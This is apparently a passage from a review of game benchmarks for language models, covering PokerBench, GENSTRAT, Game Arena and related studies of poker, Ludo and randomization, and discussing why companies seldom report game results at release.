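*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 11,000 decisions in six-player no-limit Texas Hold'em and marks each answer right or wrong. In 1,000 of these decisions, the player has seen only their two private cards. The other 10,000 come after some shared cards have been dealt. The correct answers for the early decisions come from the poker service GTO Wizard, and those for the later ones come from a solver called WASM-Postflop.

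Zhuang and colleagues kept only decisions for which the solver chose one action more than half the time, and made that action the correct answer. The queen in Kuhn poker would pass this filter, with "fold" as its only correct answer. If a solver raises 55% of the time and calls 45%, the two actions are worth the same against equilibrium play, so a model that calls loses nothing but is marked wrong. A perfect player could therefore score well below 100%, although Zhuang and colleagues argue that any nearly optimal strategy must agree with their answers.

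Folds, calls and checks (passing when there is no bet to match) each make up a quarter of the correct answers, and bets and raises together make up the last quarter. Without this balancing, folding every hand would have scored close to 90%. A player who checks whenever possible and otherwise folds still scores 50%, by getting every check and every fold right.

| Model | Correct action | Correct action and amount |
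|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.8% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on similar decisions | 80.6% | 78.3% |

Of the untrained models, only GPT-4 beat the simple rule. A small model trained on about 110,000 similar decisions scored well above GPT-4 (last row). These models are long out of date, but the result still matters for anyone who uses a fixed set of questions, because a high score may reflect practice on that kind of question more than general skill.

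To test whether more accurate models win more, Zhuang and colleagues played three training checkpoints of Llama 3 8B against each other for 50,000 hands per pair. The checkpoint with 78.3% accuracy beat the one with 66.0% by 24.8 big blinds per 100 hands (BB/100) and the one with 58.6% by 50.9. The middle checkpoint beat the weakest by 35.0. Given the spread of results that Burch and colleagues measured, the margin of error for 50,000 hands is about 11 BB/100, so luck is very unlikely to explain this order.

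However, all three versions came from the same training run. In the only match between different models, GPT-4 beat the best trained version by 22.2 BB/100, even though GPT-4 was less accurate. Zhuang and colleagues explain this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who splits evenly between rock and scissors is closer to equilibrium than one who always plays rock, but can never beat that player. The explanation is sound in principle, but the match lasted only 1,000 hands and its margin of error is about 80 BB/100, so GPT-4's win may be due to chance.

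### Choosing to randomize

A model that should mix its actions has to recognize that unpredictability helps and also produce random choices, which language models do poorly. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested only the recognition by supplying the random choices.

The game comes from a Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players secretly choose a horse they haven't used yet, and the player with the faster horse earns a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Against a player who does this, each of the 5,040 ways of pairing the horses is equally likely whatever the other player does, so no plan works better than any other.

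Before each round, the system privately gave each model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could use or ignore. Each pair of the five models played ten tournaments under each of three prompts. One prompt told the story and encouraged clever tactics, one gave only the rules, and one stated that random choice was an equilibrium. The weaker models, such as Doubao 1.5 Pro, ignored the random horse under all three prompts. The stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, used it more when the prompt stated the equilibrium and the opponent was strong. Against weaker opponents, the stronger models looked for patterns to exploit, which can earn more than equilibrium play.

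This is better evidence that the stronger models could follow advice to randomize than that they could work out the need for it without advice. With the story prompt, o4-mini's reasoning first suggested that random play might be the equilibrium, then rejected the idea. Yang's measure also counts only randomization that uses the supplied horse, so a model that randomized in another way would appear to have a fixed plan.

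### Dice positions and grudges

Jain and Kumar use 480 Ludo positions to test single decisions in a game of chance. Each position includes the die roll, but the model gets no list of legal moves. Many positions force a choice between two aims, such as capturing an opponent's piece and bringing one's own piece home.

Ludo is too large to solve fully, so the answers come from a search program. It looks two moves ahead, averages over the six possible rolls and scores the resulting positions with a formula. It won 59% of 200 games (margin of error about 7 points) against a simpler heuristic player that looks only at its own move and takes any available capture, so it is probably better than that player but far from perfect.

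When a player can either capture or bring a piece home, the search program always brings the piece home and the heuristic player always captures. DeepSeek-Chat always captured too, so it scored 0% when judged by the search program's choices and would have scored 100% by the heuristic player's. The search program's preference comes largely from its scoring formula, whose weights Jain and Kumar set by hand. In a two-player game, a finished piece adds 0.20 to the score, while sending an opponent's piece back to its base adds at most about 0.18.

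Overall, the six models agreed with the search program 40% to 46% of the time. Jain and Kumar conclude that more than half of the models' moves were suboptimal, but this is too strong because the search program is itself imperfect. The choices within each category are more informative. The search program brought pieces home and also brought new ones into play, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually did the first but rarely the second, and DeepSeek-Chat did the reverse.

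A test on another 40 boards measured whether a grievance changes a model's move. Each model saw every board twice, once with a note that there had been no earlier conflict and once with a note that an opponent had captured one of its pieces. Qwen-Plus changed its move on 33% of the boards and DeepSeek-Chat on 20%, while the other four models changed theirs on 6% or fewer. The search program, which considers only the board, never changed its move.

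Not all of these changes were retaliatory. Qwen-Plus made the retaliatory capture on 80% of boards after the grievance and on 68% without it, a rise of only 12 points. Jain and Kumar didn't compare two neutral notes with different wording, so some changes may be a reaction to the wording rather than the grievance.

### Checking the steps behind a move

A model can also choose a good move for a bad reason. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had 17 models answer two or three smaller questions before each move in eight games, then checked the answers with a program. In Connect Four, for example, the model must report whether it has a winning move and whether its opponent has one. In Texas Hold'em, it must look up its chance of winning in a list and name its best five-card hand. Each pair of models also played 20 matches, so each model has one score for its answers to these questions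 and another for its match results.

Across the 17 models, average step scores and average match results correlate at about 0.92, but in Texas Hold'em alone the correlation is about 0.32. Luck and betting are both likely reasons. Llama 3.1 70B had an above-average step score but named its hand correctly only 36% of the time, and when it mistook two pair for a full house, it tended to bet heavily and lose all its chips. Gemini Pro, an early Google model, scored only 10% on its steps but had the third-best poker result.

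A low step score can also mean that a model didn't report what it had worked out. DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro 7–3 at Connect Four and tied 8–8 with o1-preview, but scored 0.18 out of 1 for its steps, compared with o1-preview's 0.85. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often hesitated and reconsidered without stating the intermediate answers in the required form.

### Games that no model has seen

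Kuhn published the solution to his poker game in 1950, so a model could give the right frequencies from memory. Any well-known game has this problem. Lin and colleagues argue that matches between models reduce it because the players keep reaching different positions. That argument is reasonable for Othello but weaker for Tic-Tac-Toe, which has only 5,478 positions and a familiar strategy that covers all of them.

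*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids well-known games by generating new ones. Its program assembles two-player, zero-sum card games with hidden information from parts such as betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at cards. It varies the deck, hand sizes and scoring, then writes a rulebook. It rejects a game if, for example, random play takes too long or one seat wins more than 65% of decided deals. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and *GENSTRAT* selects 50 that differ as much as possible from one another.

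One of the games uses eight cards, with three in each hand. Between betting rounds, players can peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. The highest total wins, but each king carries a three-point penalty, so it is worth no more than a ten. A model that relied on its memory of ordinary poker would overvalue its kings.

Each match is a single deal, and the models play every deal in duplicate. They keep no memory of earlier deals and don't know who the opponent is. The ratings come from a version of the Bradley–Terry model that uses chips instead of wins:

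average chip margin of *i* over *j* = α_i − α_j.

The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so winning three chips gives a margin of six. The table shows the ratings from 40,412 matches. Nine models played in April and May 2026. The three marked with an asterisk joined in September and met only three to five opponents each.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
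| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
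| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The order of the top four models is uncertain. On the eight most complex games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large as on all 50 games. Part of this increase comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for them lowers the ratio to 1.35.

### Playing against the equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of the 50 games, which gives a standard that doesn't depend on the other models. Ten models played 1,080 matches against equilibrium strategies. The five leading models broke even on average, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 24 of the games, the researchers calculated the regret of each tournament decision. GPT-6 Astra chose a move with zero regret 99.1% of the time.

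GPT-6 Astra did not randomize as an equilibrium player would, however. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium mixes, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. Its moves had zero regret but were predictable. An ideal opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from this predictability, compared with 0.13 against the weakest models. Both figures assume equilibrium play everywhere else, so they don't measure a model's full exploitability.

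One three-card game shows why equilibrium play doesn't always win the most chips. The rules reveal who holds the queen, and at equilibrium a player with the jack bluffs 9 times in 13. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out this frequency. But Llama 3.3 70B called every time it held the queen, so each of GPT-6 Astra's bluffs against it lost six chips. GPT-5.4 always folded the queen, which happened to be right because the other models rarely bluffed.

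The solved games also tend to be easier. Most of the other 23 were too large to solve on one machine, and the regret calculation covered only two of the 16 hardest games. The gaps between models are widest in those games, where the only evidence comes from matches between models.

### Do results carry over to new games?

Before testing the models on ten more generated games, Shadarevian and colleagues predicted how strong each would be from its results on the first 50. For the ten models tested, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. The ranking from the first 50 games had a correlation of 0.83 with results on ten card games without betting. On six other games, including a market, a contract negotiation and a board game with a partly hidden map, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88.

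These correlations are much higher than the 0.16 between the chess and poker rankings in Game Arena. The range of models may be one reason, since almost any test of strategy would put GPT-6 Astra above Llama 3.3 70B, and a few such easy comparisons raise the correlation. Results for individual models were less consistent across games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first of ten in the board game but eighth in a card game about secret objectives.

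General ability doesn't seem to fully explain the link between the card-game ratings and the results on the six games. Scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers, predicted those results less well than the card-game ratings. After controlling for LMArena scores, the card-game ratings still had a correlation of 0.90 with the results, though with only ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

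Recognizing poker doesn't explain the ranking either. The leading models' advantage grew as the games became less like Kuhn poker or Leduc Hold'em, whereas recognition would have made it largest in the most similar games. The relationship disappeared after the study controlled for complexity. This is only indirect evidence about famous games, because the study compared generated games with each other and not with chess or full Texas Hold'em. New rules prevent a model from recalling a solution, but it can still use general principles learned from poker, such as when to bluff.

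### Plans and opponents

Decisions that are good individually may not form a good strategy. Against an equilibrium opponent in Kuhn poker, the first player can open with either a bet or a pass when holding a jack or a king. All four choices have zero regret, so a test that scored each decision separately would find no mistake in a player who always bets the jack and always passes with the king. But every opening bet this player makes is a bluff. An opponent who noticed would call with every queen and king, and the player's loss would rise from 1/18 to 7/18 of a chip per hand.

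The evaluator also chooses which positions the model sees, whereas in a full game the players' moves create them. PokerBench assumes that everyone has played an equilibrium strategy before the model's decision. In its match against the trained Llama model, GPT-4 sometimes made an unorthodox bet that is rare in equilibrium play, and it won every hand in which it did. The match was too short to show that this bet caused the overall result, but the bet put the trained model in situations that its training had barely covered.

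Single decisions can't show whether a model learns about its opponent either, nor can single deals without memory. Shadarevian and colleagues came closest to testing this by having models play against fixed programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1 with the description. Without it they scored 0.81 and 0.71, and they had no earlier deals from which to work out the strategy.

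## Why the gaps persist

There are two gaps to explain. The first is that researchers have built hardly any suites in which models play each other at a game with dice and no hidden information, apart from Pig. The second is that companies seldom mention the existing suites for poker, Werewolf and many other games when they release a new model.

### What companies report at release

Google DeepMind lists 17 benchmarks on its page for Gemini 4, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 14. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) names six from OpenAI's announcement.

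| Release | Tests named | Closest to a game | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 17 | Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business | None named |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 14 | RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robot | None named |
| GPT-6.2 | 6, according to Newsroom America | Vals Science Index, which includes experiments on a simulated system | None named |

Many of these tests take a large number of turns. In OSWorld the model operates a computer, and Agents' Last Exam consists of multistep professional work. Several others concern cybersecurity, where a real attacker would face a defender, but the tables contain only a percentage score and no mention of a live defender.

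Vending-Bench 2 is the most likely to involve chance. The model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its bank balance. Gemini 4 Carbon scored $16,484, GPT-6 Astra $15,515 and Claude Fable 5.1 $5,422. Google DeepMind's table gives no margin of error, so if demand in the simulation varies at random, the $969 difference between the top two could be due to luck.

Games also appear in other release documents, but the model plays alone in each of the following three. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes Vending-Bench. According to Vellum, Anthropic also used Slay the Spire to illustrate how much that model gained from keeping notes in files.

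The most surprising omission is in Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4, which has no Game Arena results even though Google DeepMind built the suite with Kaggle and a team at Google Cloud. Google DeepMind gives no reason for its choice of tests, so any explanation of the reporting gap is partly guesswork. Benchmark designers have been more open about the obstacles they face.

### A gap that designers may not see

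Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues want future Game Arena games to test long-horizon planning, negotiation, reasoning about what others think, strategic deception, and cooperation between players whose interests partly conflict. They do not list coping with chance in games without hidden information.

Their introduction may explain why they left out a dice game with an open board. It links planning and search to games with perfect information, such as chess, and reasoning about probabilities to games with imperfect information, such as poker. If that division were right, a suite with both chess and poker would already cover chance. This explanation is an inference, since they never discuss the omission.

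Such a game would help explain why their chess and poker rankings differ so much, and it shouldn't take much programming. Each Game Arena game consists of a settings file and a program that applies the rules, and the developers adapted some games from existing libraries. Strong backgammon programs have existed for decades, so an opponent of known strength would be easier to find for backgammon than for Werewolf. Even so, the ten-game version of November 2026 doesn't include one.

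### Paying for both players

In a test with fixed answers, the evaluator pays only for the model under test. In a match between models, the evaluator pays for both. Suppose that model *i* costs c_i per game and that each pair plays *g* games. Each of the *N* models then plays g(N − 1) games, and the whole tournament costs

g(N − 1)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N).

When every pair of models plays each other, each added model has to play all the others, so the number of games grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Game Arena's 11 chess models played 2,200 games at 40 per pair. At the same rate, the 39 models in the November version would need 29,640 games, more than 13 times as many for about 3.5 times the models.

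Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say they limited their tournaments to leading models from five companies so that they could run enough matches between each pair.

Patel spent about $20,000 on the Blood on the Clocktower tournament, including the cost of building the harness, so the 386 games cost at most $52 each. The November version of Game Arena cost $1.44 million, or just under $10 per episode. Across 39 models and ten games, that averages about $3,700 per model for each game, or somewhat more if some models skipped some games.

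Tests without opponents can be expensive too. The Decoder reports the cost of running Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives costs for a test of AI research with only five tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model generated 275 million tokens (short pieces of text) for the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. At $40 per million tokens, this output alone would cost $11,000.

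| Test | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | About $2,174 |
| RSI Index (five AI research tasks) | Claude Fable 5.1 | $1,481 |
| RSI Index | Claude Opus 5 | $1,886 |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | $11,000 for output alone |
| One game in Game Arena | Average of 39 models | At least $3,700 |

The Game Arena figure averages cheap and expensive models, while the other figures are for expensive ones, so a top model would probably cost more than $3,700 per game. The costs are still of the same order of magnitude.

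Matches also take time because moves have to be made one after another, whereas an evaluator can send out a thousand exam questions at once. At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 takes about 232 seconds to begin an answer, according to Artificial Analysis. A Game Arena poker episode has about 258 decisions per player, so one player's decisions would take almost 17 hours. Running many episodes at once shortens the tournament, but each episode still takes just as long.

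All these costs have become easier to limit. A fixed program costs almost nothing to run, and adaptive scheduling more than halved the number of episodes in Game Arena. A new model can also be rated without playing every opponent, as three late entrants were in GENSTRAT, although their ratings were about half as precise as the others.

Cost remains a good reason for small research groups to avoid large tournaments, especially in games of chance, which need many more episodes. But it does little to explain what the largest companies leave out of their releases. Google, for example, has already paid for the matches and could add the results to a table at no extra cost.

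### When opponents improve or disappear

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues present changing opponents as an advantage of Game Arena because they keep the test from becoming too easy. But when the opponents change, a model's score can fall even if it plays as well as before.

They acknowledge that new models arrive often and older ones are retired or become unavailable, which makes results harder to compare over time and can "fragment the underlying match graph". In this graph, each point is a model, and a line connects any two models that have played each other.

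Fragmentation matters because a Bradley–Terry model predicts results only from the differences between ratings. If language models from 2025 and 2027 have played only opponents from their own year, adding 500 points to every 2027 rating wouldn't change the prediction for any game, so the data can't show which generation is stronger.

A single pairing between an old model and a new one is enough to link the two groups, but the link is imprecise. If the two models play 40 games and win 20 each, the margin of error on the win rate is about 15 percentage points, or 110 Elo points. Any comparison between the generations that relies on this link is at least that uncertain. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues leave a solution to future work, including rules for adding new models and keeping the graph of pairings connected.

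Fixed programs, such as Stockfish at set skill levels or the graded opponents in BotzoneBench, already solve part of the problem because they stay at the same strength and remain available. They work best in games that programs already play well, so they are less help in Werewolf or open-ended negotiation, where a player has to hold a conversation. Evaluators could keep some open models as permanent opponents for those games, since a company can't withdraw a model that others have downloaded, but they would need to add stronger ones from time to time.

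Fixed tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, so neither test can measure much further progress. Test designers respond with new versions, and many tests in the release tables now have a version number.

A model's score can depend on who publishes it, even on the same version of a benchmark. Google DeepMind's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 63.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, using results from Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's table lists it at 68.1%. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures are 43.3% and 52.6%. The settings may have differed. Anthropic also notes that each company's scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, come from different tasks.

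Changes in opponents are a problem for tracking progress over several years, but they matter much less in a release table, which compares models available at the same time.

### Harness work and the appeal of one number

A game benchmark needs a program that checks moves, a rule for illegal moves and a choice of opponents, while a test with fixed answers needs only questions and a way to mark them. The rule for illegal moves differs between games even within Game Arena, where a Werewolf player that fails repeatedly loses only a turn.

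Prompts also need care. The chess harness includes earlier moves in the prompt because some older models had trouble reading the compact notation for the position. The prompt also specifies the strongest move because a model might otherwise reasonably aim for a friendly or entertaining game.

Werewolf took the most preparation. Under the standard rules, the villagers had an easy plan. The Seer, who can learn other players' roles, revealed itself at once, and the Doctor protected it every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested four sets of rules, running 500 games under each with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight roles. The villagers won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. When the Doctor could not protect itself, they still won 72.4%. The final rules also stop the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, eliminate nobody when a vote is tied, and rotate who speaks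 and votes first. Under these rules, the villagers won 56.7%.

The designers thus ran 2,000 games to settle the rules. Another model might find a different plan that upsets the balance again.

The results are also hard to combine. GPT-5.2 has a chess rating of 933, poker winnings of 47 BB/100 and a Werewolf rating of −1.12%, and averaging these would be meaningless. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that the lack of a common scale makes it harder to judge performance across the suite. Percentage scores are much easier to combine. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that the model had gained five points over GPT-6 Astra and trailed only Claude Fable 5.2.

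Companies publish awkward scores for other benchmarks, so awkward scoring is probably not why they leave out games. Vending-Bench 2 is scored in dollars. Anthropic reports both an Elo rating and a percentage from a marking scheme for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and a different model comes first on each. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on the marking scheme but trails it by 1785 to 1800 on Elo. An Elo rating for office work depends on the other models in the comparison, just as one for chess does.

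The work of building a harness is still a good reason not to create a new game suite, but a weaker reason not to use an existing one, because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released their harness and data, and the November version of Game Arena has an overall rating.

### Whether game results matter outside games

The remaining reason is relevance, which is partly why Liu and colleagues filled AgentBench mostly with practical computer work. Companies don't give this reason for leaving games out, but their release pages are consistent with it, because they promote uses that a poker result reveals little about. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "a new standard for professional work". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations, electronic devices and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

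Safety documents focus on other capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not skill at competing with other players.

Shadarevian and colleagues reasonably answer in GENSTRAT that models already act in markets and auctions, where other participants have their own goals. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also defend games, saying that the abilities their games test apply directly to financial strategy, supply-chain planning and disaster response. They also propose Werewolf as a safe setting for studying how models deceive and how well they detect deception.

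But they don't test whether models that win at poker also plan supply chains better, and their own results give some reason for doubt. If a chess ranking predicts poker results so poorly, a poker ranking may not predict purchasing results well either. GENSTRAT offers better evidence, because its card-game ratings predicted results in a market and a contract negotiation fairly well, but both of these were still games with exact rules and scores.

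The relevance objection is weaker against games of chance than against competitive games. Much of the work on the release pages has no opponent. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 coordinating more than a thousand subagents, for example, but these are helpers that share its task. Uncertain outcomes are harder to avoid. A supply-chain planner who doesn't know next month's demand may have no opponent, and that problem has at least as much in common with a dice game as with poker. Yet two-player dice games are the ones that suites most often lack.

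Graded opponents and adaptive scheduling make games cheaper to run and easier to compare, but they do not answer the relevance objection. Answering it would require a study of whether game results predict how well models handle real negotiations or planning under uncertainty, beyond what their general ability predicts.
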